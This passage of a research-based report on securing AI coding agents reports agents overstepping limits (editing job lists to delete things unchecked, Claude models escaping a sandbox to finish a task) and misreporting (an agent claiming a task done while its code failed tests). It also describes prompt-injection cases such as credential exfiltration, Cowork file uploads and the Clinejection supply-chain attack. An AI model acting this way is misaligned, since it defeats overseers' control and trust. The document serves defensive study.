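The file edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without a classifier check because developers can review and reverse them later. In this test, the folder contained the lists of jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, unchecked by the classifier. Few projects keep such lists in the folder, but many keep settings there that control live systems.

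Even among the actions that the classifier checked, its miss rate was 70.3%. In March, Anthropic had cited mass deletion of branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode should block. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions on branches.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a likely reason by running the same 128 requests on newer versions of three agents. The checkers missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark's answer key might allow deleting only Alex's files when the request didn't specify whose files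 to delete.

The team then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Agent | Miss rate, without → with the sentence | False positive rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The rates without the sentence come from a repeat of the original checks. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the 24 actions the first time, 16 in this repeat and 10 in another, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

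Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing information. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses for Claude Code fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, Claude Code with this checker blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

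The 81% and the 17% describe different situations, and Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't comparable. Anthropic's 17% comes from overreach that somebody had noticed in real work. Ji and colleagues got the 81% in tests that deliberately left the boundary unclear and put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Neither study measures how often ordinary requests are this ambiguous. The 81% also comes from simulated systems, with one run per request and a model from early 2026. A language model labelled the actions, although a person agreed with it on 44 of 50.

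Users can partly compensate for this weakness by stating a task's scope, which can prevent mistakes the checker would otherwise have to catch. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements always covered every limit, including any that a real user might not think of.

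### Checking what a command does

Even a precise request doesn't show what is inside a program that the agent runs. The same cleaning command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project's files determine what the command does. Willison raises a similar concern about harmful packages that look like a normal part of a project, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop them.

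Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves the state of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

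The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

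Caper can reverse changes only inside the sandbox. It can't recall data that has already left the sandbox, so the tests ran without internet access. A team whose agent needs to download packages would have to decide which sites the agent may reach.

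## Sandboxes, limited privileges and data-flow rules

Limits on what an agent can access still work when both the model and the person or classifier approving its actions are wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Because the instructions came from the user, a model trained to put its user first had no outside instructions to resist. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach, would have helped.

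Designers of these defences assume that someone will sometimes fool the agent, so they limit the damage it can then do. Ordinary software enforces these limits. If the operating system blocks access to a file, no wording in a prompt can change that, whereas the right wording might get a model judging the same request to allow it.

### Fixed rules against a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) makes a strong case for enforcement in ordinary application code. The researchers put three secrets in the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters off. An adaptive attacker made ten attempts per round until nearly everything had leaked or 500 rounds had passed.

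| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Written ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on outgoing answers | No leak in 500 |
| All of these together | No leak in 500 |

The output filter is simple code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 further attacks on the two configurations that included the filter, but it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

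The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text, so an answer that encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Swept AI, which ran the study with the University of Michigan, also sells this kind of testing. The study tested a chatbot with secrets in its prompt rather than a coding agent.

Ordinary code isn't enough by itself either. The filter on incoming messages, which combined fixed rules with a model's judgement, failed first. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, but there were only three secrets to look for. Fixed rules work best on things a developer can list completely, such as the folders a program may change. The study also recommends keeping secrets out of prompts, which is safer than any filter.

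### Sandboxes for files and networks

A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files outside the project folder but write only inside it, and it has no network access by default. Commands within these limits mostly run without approval, and Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. Because the agent can read so many files, preventing it from leaking secrets depends heavily on the network block.

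Many tasks need network access, for example to download packages, so teams often list the sites an agent may contact. Even a short list can be too broad. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own access token.

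### Narrow credentials and the Cline incident

A thief can use a stolen credential only for what it permits, and only until it expires. Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

Limiting privileges matters most for automated jobs that read text from strangers. The project behind Cline, a widely used coding agent, had an AI bot that sorted new GitHub issues. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a chain of weaknesses that began with this bot. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the chain combined prompt injection, tampering with a shared build cache, and weak separation of credentials. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Cline's maintainers merged a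 fix about 30 minutes after Khan's post and deleted the vulnerable jobs the same day.

Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. This version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

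Separate permissions would have contained the attack at its start. A bot that sorts issues only needs to read and label them. If it can't run commands or write to a cache that the release process uses, an attacker who takes it over can do little more than mislabel issues.

A short-lived release token would have been a second barrier. The bad version appeared on 17 February, eight days after the vulnerable jobs were removed, so the attacker had probably stolen the token before their removal. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time of the release. Cline cancelled the compromised token only after the bad release.

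### Rules for each action

A sandbox controls access to files and connections, but many agents also act through tools such as an email program or a payment service. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. The rules for a bot that sorts issues might let it read any issue but add only the labels "bug" and "question". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

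In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones blocked. Progent requires approval for changes that would, and applies the rest automatically. An injection that fools the rule-writing model therefore can't give the agent new permissions without approval.

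With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, so the results depend on how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed review.

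Each tool in AgentDojo has a narrow purpose, but a coding agent's command line can do almost anything. The easiest version of Progent to install can't check an agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent usually include the command line.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested permission limits on coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets the maximum permissions for a task using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It then gives each of several cooperating agents only some of those permissions. The agent that runs the tests can't edit the program, and the agent that edits the program gets only the access it needs for the repair.

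The team used Qwen3.5-Flash to repair five small Python projects. They placed the injection in five kinds of text and ran each combination three times, giving 75 runs per row.

| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
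| CapScope, separate rights for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the injections asked for ordinary steps, such as changing a project file. A single policy for the task also had to allow many of these steps because the repair itself required edits. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 runs with CapScope, so the improvement came from the limits rather than a more careful model.

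CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions. In two of its seven failed repairs, the initial permissions did not allow a necessary edit. The edits needed for a large redesign would be harder to predict from a list of file names.

### Following data from its source

A connection can be harmless until the agent has read something private, and permissions alone can't account for that change. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Data-flow designs therefore track where information came from and check each action against that history.

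CaMeL makes its plan only from the user's request, before it sees any untrusted text. It writes the plan as a small program in restricted Python. Untrusted text can supply values for the program, such as a date, but can't add a step. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the values came from.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, allows the plan to change along the way. It gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. If the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

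R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one file, and Ben, Cem and Dina may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the fault described in bug report 12 for a calendar program. The report links to a sample calendar on a public website.

1. The agent plans from the user's request: read the report, find the fault, change the code and run the tests.
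2. The system labels the report untrusted and public. The agent receives a placeholder instead of the text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and answers narrow questions, such as whether it links to a sample file.
3. The agent opens a settings file that only the project's team may read.
4. The agent asks to download the sample. The address came from untrusted text, and the request could carry something from the settings file to a website that isn't on its list of readers. The system blocks the download or asks the user.

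If the agent hadn't opened the settings file, a typical rule would allow it to download the sample, because it would have nothing private to leak. CaMeL would allow the download only if the original plan included that step.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

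| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text behind placeholders mainly let the agent complete tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. But averaged over the four settings, task completion still fell from 84% for the unprotected ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with checks.

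Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks are impossible by design. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks prevent. The checks would also stop a coding agent from carrying out whatever a bug report requests, even if the user wanted it to.

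Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security. The proof covers only the enforcement of the rules, not whether the rules are right for a particular company.

### Data-flow rules on the command line

A command such as "run the tests" can open hundreds of files, so the system can't tell in advance what data the command will use. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) solves this by monitoring the command as it runs. It records which files and websites the command reads and combines their labels. It checks each network request before sending it. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it or the user approves.

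The team tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 everyday work tasks, including sorting software issues, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times. They tested attacks only on the work tasks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model did after it read the injection. The results below are for agents without anyone to approve exceptions.

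| Protection | Attack success rate | Work tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels without monitoring of commands | 0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The 100% means that the loose sandbox would have stopped none of the attacks. It doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Sol always obeys injections, because the test gave the attacker control. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but it made files read-only, so the agent could do almost none of the command-line work.

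With Flowsh, the agent completed all 24 runs of work tasks that didn't mix untrusted and private data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. When a simulated approver could permit exceptions, the agent completed 21 of those 27.

That approver never made a mistake, unlike the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. Flowsh does give people less to review, with 0.4 requests per completed Terminal-Bench task. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request the approver saw was the attack. No one has tested whether real users would refuse it.

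The Terminal-Bench result depends on generous labels. Kim and colleagues marked the task files as trusted and public, so the rules against leaks had little to block. A private project with contributions from strangers would probably cause many more interruptions. The researchers also marked package collections as trusted, although these can contain malicious packages, as the Cline incident suggests. Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, which caused 21 failures in tasks that needed a server or virtual machine to keep running. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than with the loose sandbox.

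### What can still go wrong inside the limits

An agent with permission to edit a project can damage it. Under the settings in these tests, Flowsh lets an agent that has read untrusted text change most files in the project folder. If a bug report led it to weaken a password check, the change would go through without a request for approval. The 0% attack success rate doesn't cover such edits, because the attacks aimed to leak data or overwrite protected files. CapScope has the same gap if the injection reaches the agent allowed to make the repair, so with either system someone has to examine the changed code itself.

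A permitted command can also hide a harmful one. Caper addresses this problem with trial runs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files or start other programs. Fixed rules handle the common cases, and a language model decides whether the remaining calls are safe and necessary for the task.

In tests on bug-fixing tasks from real projects, AgentBouncer cut the success rate of 340 attacks, including malicious tools and poisoned test files, from 99.41% to 10.59%. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, but AgentBouncer added 47 seconds per task. Software blocks the call, but a model makes the hard decisions, so AgentBouncer can't guarantee protection as a fixed rule can. But it can stop harm that a rule that checks only the visible command would miss.

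The software that enforces these limits can also have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has been dependable, but in Cowork, the network filter that the company wrote itself failed.

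## Getting models to write more secure code

A well-confined coding agent can still write insecure code, and models often do so even when nobody is attacking them. Developers have tried to prevent this with reminders in the prompt, extra training, limits on which words a model may choose and warnings from static analysis tools. How well these methods appear to work depends heavily on how researchers score the code.

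### How often generated code is insecure

Models wrote secure code in 56% of tests on average, according to the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells code scanning tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and more than half of the models tested scored between 50% and 53%. The average in Veracode's first report was 55%.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 short tasks. In each one, the model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, and Veracode's own static analyser checks each result for flaws.

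The average pass rate depends greatly on which flaws are tested. Models passed 87% of the tests for weak encryption and 83% of those for SQL injection, where a user's input can change a database query. They passed only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, and 12% of those for forged log entries. Testing only the first two flaws would give an average of 85%. Each flaw has the same number of tasks, so the average across all four should be about 49%. The 56% average may cover a different set of models.

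BaxBench tests complete web applications. The model writes the server program from a specification, and the testers run it, check that it works and then attack it. Farinha (2026) quotes the benchmark's published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*. The model's applications worked 86.2% of the time, and 56.1% worked and withstood every attack. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 84 of the benchmark's Python tasks in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

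SusVibes, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), tests agents on large existing projects. The agent adds a feature whose original version contained a security flaw, and hidden tests check whether the agent's version has the same flaw. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks and tells the agent to follow security best practices. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the company's results for two models from September 2026.

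| Test | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| BaxBench, Python only | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 65.9% | 38.9% | 59% |
| SusVibes | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| SusVibes | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

The models tested on SusVibes are newer but still score lower, probably because its tasks are harder. For each task, at least one human programmer has already written vulnerable code. *SecPI* (2026) suggests that BaxBench's unusual format may lower the scores of models that program well elsewhere.

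Veracode's average has hardly moved, but the SusVibes scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code scored 6.1% for working, secure code in a February 2026 test, and the highest score in a mid-2026 snapshot of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) was 24.0%. Fable 5.1 has since reached about 37%. The claim that AI code security has stalled therefore fits Veracode's short tasks better than it fits work on real projects.

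Agents pass some SusVibes tasks by recalling the original fixes, which are public. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that Claude Opus 5's score fell from 46.4% to 32.4% after the company removed solutions that a language model judged the agent had recalled or looked up. Fable 5.1's score fell only from 41.3% to 37.4%, slightly above the 36.9% in the later post. The corrected scores are also uncertain, because they depend on the language model's judgements.

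Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of the programs the original GitHub Copilot wrote were vulnerable. They tested this early completion model on tasks chosen for their security risks, and the figure is now only of historical interest.

### Why security and function need a single score

Suppose a function should return files from a public folder. The security test requests a file outside that folder and passes if the function doesn't return it.

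| Program | Works | Passes the security test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns any file on the computer | Yes | No | No |
| Returns files only from the folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always returns nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Crashes when it starts | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Scored separately, these programs look 50% functional and 75% secure, although only one of the four is usable.

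The share of working programs that are secure can also mislead. Here it is one in two. If a defence broke the first program without fixing its flaw, the share would rise to one in one, but there would still be only one program that works and is secure. The most useful score is therefore the share of all tasks on which the program both works and is secure.

### Security reminders

The easiest defence is to add a sentence about security to the prompt. BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 compare a general reminder to follow security best practices with a detailed one that names the weaknesses the tests will check.

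| Reminder | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| General | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Names the tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% |

The general reminder provided about 80% of the improvement. The detailed reminder is unrealistic because a developer rarely knows in advance which weaknesses an attacker will try. Even with it, almost a third of the applications failed or were insecure. SusVibes agents also receive a general reminder, so their scores are low even with this defence.

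Warning a model about the wrong weakness may not help much. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared warnings chosen for each task with randomly chosen ones. With the relevant warnings, 94.4% of the C++ code from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was safe, against 14.1% with random ones. In Java, the rates were 95.8% and 66.9%. These rates measure only safety, not whether the programs worked.

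Farinha tested a way to choose relevant requirements without knowing the security tests. A search tool matches the task's description to a security manual and returns the requirements that seem to apply. On 59 short Python tasks, the number whose code passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, but the number whose code passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose only from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance.

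On 28 BaxBench scenarios, the requirements raised the share of working applications that were secure from 65% to 86%. But fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Some of the lost applications failed because they were stricter than the test allowed. One, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used one with five. The specification set no length, so the test may be at fault in such cases. Other applications had real errors, including a check that rejected every valid input. Farinha wrote both the manual and the tool and ran each task only once per condition, so the result needs independent replication.

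### Project rule files

A team can put its security reminders in the project's rule file so that nobody has to retype them, but few teams write much about security there. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that about 4.4% of the instructions in rule files for the Cursor agent concerned security. A typical security instruction tells the agent to use prepared database statements, which prevent SQL injection. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a separate study in which 14.8% of 2,303 agent instruction files mentioned security.

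There is little evidence that rule files improve the code that agents write. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a 278-word rule file on four coding agents. For three, scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth reported that it had finished the task although its code failed most of the tests.

The same experiment was meant to test whether the rule file would keep agents from forbidden actions, such as installing a planted package. A scripting error left an enforced block switched on at three of the four boundaries whenever the rule file was in use, so the results can't separate the file's effect from the block's. The experiment also tested only one rule file, and a short list of project-specific requirements might do better.

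### Training on secure examples

Reminders rely on the model's existing training, whereas SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) adds training on pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. This leaves the model itself unchanged and produces a short series of vectors, called a prefix, which goes in front of every prompt and makes the model favour code like the fixed versions. A second prefix makes it favour vulnerable code, which is useful for testing. Each model needs its own prefixes, and using them requires access to the model's internals.

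SafeCoder, from 2024, fine-tunes the model on a mixture of ordinary programming examples and 465 security fixes covering 23 kinds of flaw. For the tokens that a fix added, it uses the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. For the tokens that the fix removed, it uses

−log(1 − p).

This loss is 2.3 if the model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.9, but 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model away from the flawed version as well as towards the fixed one. The ordinary examples help it keep its general programming ability.

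Newer methods train agents on more than finished code. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training an agent to plan for security, write secure code and test it, then having it learn from the results of running its code. The agent's security score rose by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes, which included kinds of flaw absent from its training. The share of SusVibes tasks with working code rose by 13.6 points. Because a program has to work before it can pass the security test on SusVibes, some of the security gain may come from better programming.

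### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits the model's choices as it writes. A developer specifies code that must appear, such as a safe database call, or code that must not appear. The decoder is the program that picks each next token from the model's probabilities, and it rules out any choice that would break a constraint.

Suppose the model gives an unsafe function a probability of 60%, a safe one 30% and everything else 10%. If a constraint forbids the unsafe function, the decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so the safe function rises to 75%. A constraint that requires certain code is harder to enforce, because the decoder may have to try several continuations before it finds one that includes that code.

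CodeGuard+ applied constrained decoding to secure code generation in 2024. The constraints are reliable, but they control only the text of the program, so a model can include a required safety check and then ignore its result. Someone also has to write suitable constraints for each task, and the decoder needs access to the model's token probabilities.

### Secure-coding methods under altered prompts

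In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues' *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec repeatedly scans a program with the static analyser Bandit, repairs a graph of the program's structure and turns the repair into a better prompt. The team changed the comments and descriptions around the code without changing the tasks. For example, they rewrote instructions as a beginner's informal questions and, in a separate test, reversed any security advice.

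By the methods' own security metrics, the changes did moderate damage. SVEN's rate of secure code was 93.7% with normal prompts and fell by about 13 percentage points when the advice was reversed. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's rose from 88% to 95%, which is suspicious because PromSec uses Bandit both to guide its repairs and to score them.

The team then used CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose tests check both that code works and that it is secure. The table below gives the rate of secure code by each method's own measure, then the share of programs that passed the joint tests with normal and altered prompts.

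| Method | Own security measure | Joint tests, normal prompts | Security advice reversed | Informal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 93.7% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 89.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 88% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Very little of the claimed security remained, but most of the drop came from using new tasks and requiring the code to work, rather than from altered prompts. With normal prompts, the static analyser CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, although 60.0% of them didn't work. In one case, PromSec wrote sound code for creating an encryption key but left out the function the task specified, so the tests couldn't call it.

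Most of the broken code may be due to weak underlying models rather than the methods. SVEN was tested on CodeGen, an early family of small models. The version with 2.7 billion parameters solved 14.0% of HumanEval's Python problems on the first attempt without SVEN and 11.7% with it. A model that weak would have failed most of the new tasks even without SVEN. Tessa and colleagues didn't run the undefended models on CodeSecEval, so nobody can calculate how much of the original improvement survived.

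The paper's headline figures, that 3% to 17% of programs were both working and secure, are also inconsistent with its joint-test results. They are supposed to count only programs that passed the joint tests, CodeQL, Bandit and a review by GPT-4o, so they can't be higher than the rates for the joint tests alone. But with normal prompts, the headline rates for SVEN (7.0%), SafeCoder (10.2%) and PromSec (15.5%) all exceed those rates. SVEN's rate is identical to the share that GPT-4o judged secure, so the team may not have applied the joint tests in the final count.

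### Warnings from static analysis

Static analysers are fast and cheap, so many teams already use them to check finished code before release. In a November 2026 study, Lunghi and colleagues present Steering, a method that instead uses the analysers' warnings while the model is still writing the code.

1. After each completed line, run the analyser Semgrep on the program so far.
2. If it raises an alert, stop the model and delete the flagged line and everything after it.
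3. Add the alert to the end of the user's request, with advice on how to fix the problem. Tell the model to follow the advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. Let the model continue. If the same alert returns, start the program again from the beginning.

Steering makes at most five such corrections. A simpler version, Comment, inserts the warning into the code as a comment. The team compared both with PromSec, FDSP and Self-Refine, all of which revise complete programs. FDSP also uses an analyser, while in Self-Refine the model criticises its own work without one.

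The most favourable benchmark was RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers flagged a test model's solutions to them. A language model judged whether each program worked and was secure. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with the number of tokens it wrote compared with the number it wrote without guidance.

| Method | Works | Secure | Both | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
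| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1× |

Steering came close to the best result with far fewer tokens than FDSP, but it broke many programs that would otherwise have worked. Running the analyser after every line also raised the average time from 2 seconds to about 19. Self-Refine did almost as well as Steering without any analyser, so a model may get much of the gain by reviewing its own code. The study didn't test a simple security reminder, which would have added almost no overhead.

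No method significantly improved the combined score of the two other models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. These models could sometimes make a local change, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, but they often broke the program when a fix meant reorganising it. When a rule flagged code for running text as a program, steering fixed 21 of 33 cases for DeepSeek and broke none. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fixed 2 of 63 cases and broke 23.

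#### When a warning contradicts the task

BaxBench requires the application to accept connections from every network so that the testers can reach it, but Semgrep has a rule against this setting. In 79 of 83 cases where the rule raised an alert and the unguided program worked, the models removed the required setting, even though the prompt told them to put the task first.

For DeepSeek, Steering cut the share of applications that the testers successfully attacked from 32.1% to 22.2%, but it also cut the share that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The drop in successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean the code was more secure, because attackers can't break into an application they can't reach.

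All 83 cases involve a single rule, so they don't show how often models follow bad warnings in general. With another rule, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing warnings that conflict with the specification before they reach the model.

#### A circular test

Counting the remaining alerts is an unreliable way to score guidance based on an analyser's warnings, because a model that has seen the warnings can learn to avoid the flagged pattern without fixing the underlying problem. Similarly, a program can avoid an attack only because it doesn't work.

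Lunghi and colleagues used RiskyPy to compare four kinds of guidance (Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP) with no guidance on three models, making 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts increased significantly in all 12, by between 12.3 and 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were judged secure by the independent judge increased significantly in only two, both for DeepSeek. With Steering, DeepSeek's share of working programs without alerts rose by 47.0 points, while its share of working programs judged secure rose by 11.9.

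The independent judge isn't perfect either. Two experts labelled 50 programs and agreed with each other on only 66% of them, while the judge agreed with one expert on 74% and with the other on 72%. The other ten comparisons do make the analyser's own score a poor measure of its benefit, but they don't prove that guidance had no effect, because a study with 73 tasks could have missed small gains.

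#### Flaws the analyser can't see

A model that fixed every flaw it was warned about would still leave most flaws in place on some tasks. SecEvalPlus, the part of CodeSecEval that Lunghi and colleagues used, tests for many weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern in the code. Depending on the model, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the failing programs, so Steering had nothing to correct in the rest.

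On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs that worked, but between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure, according to the judge. For DeepSeek, 47.6% of the flagged working programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs, so an alert barely raised the chance that a program was insecure.

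## Checking generated code before release

Even the best models write insecure code, so a team has to check each finished change for flaws. Suppose a coding agent adds a feature to an online shop that lets customers download their invoices. The change contains four mistakes. It puts the access key for the shop's storage service in a settings file, it depends on a package that doesn't exist, and it builds a database query directly from what the customer types. It also never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, so customers can download each other's invoices.

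### Tests

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The shop's tests would expose the missing package, because the installation would fail. Once someone fixed that, a test that requests an invoice and gets the right file would pass despite the other three mistakes. Finding the missing ownership check would require a test in which one customer requests another's invoice. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have omitted the rule from both. Tests of function alone can miss many insecure programs. On SusVibes, fewer than half of Claude Fable 5.1's working programs were secure.

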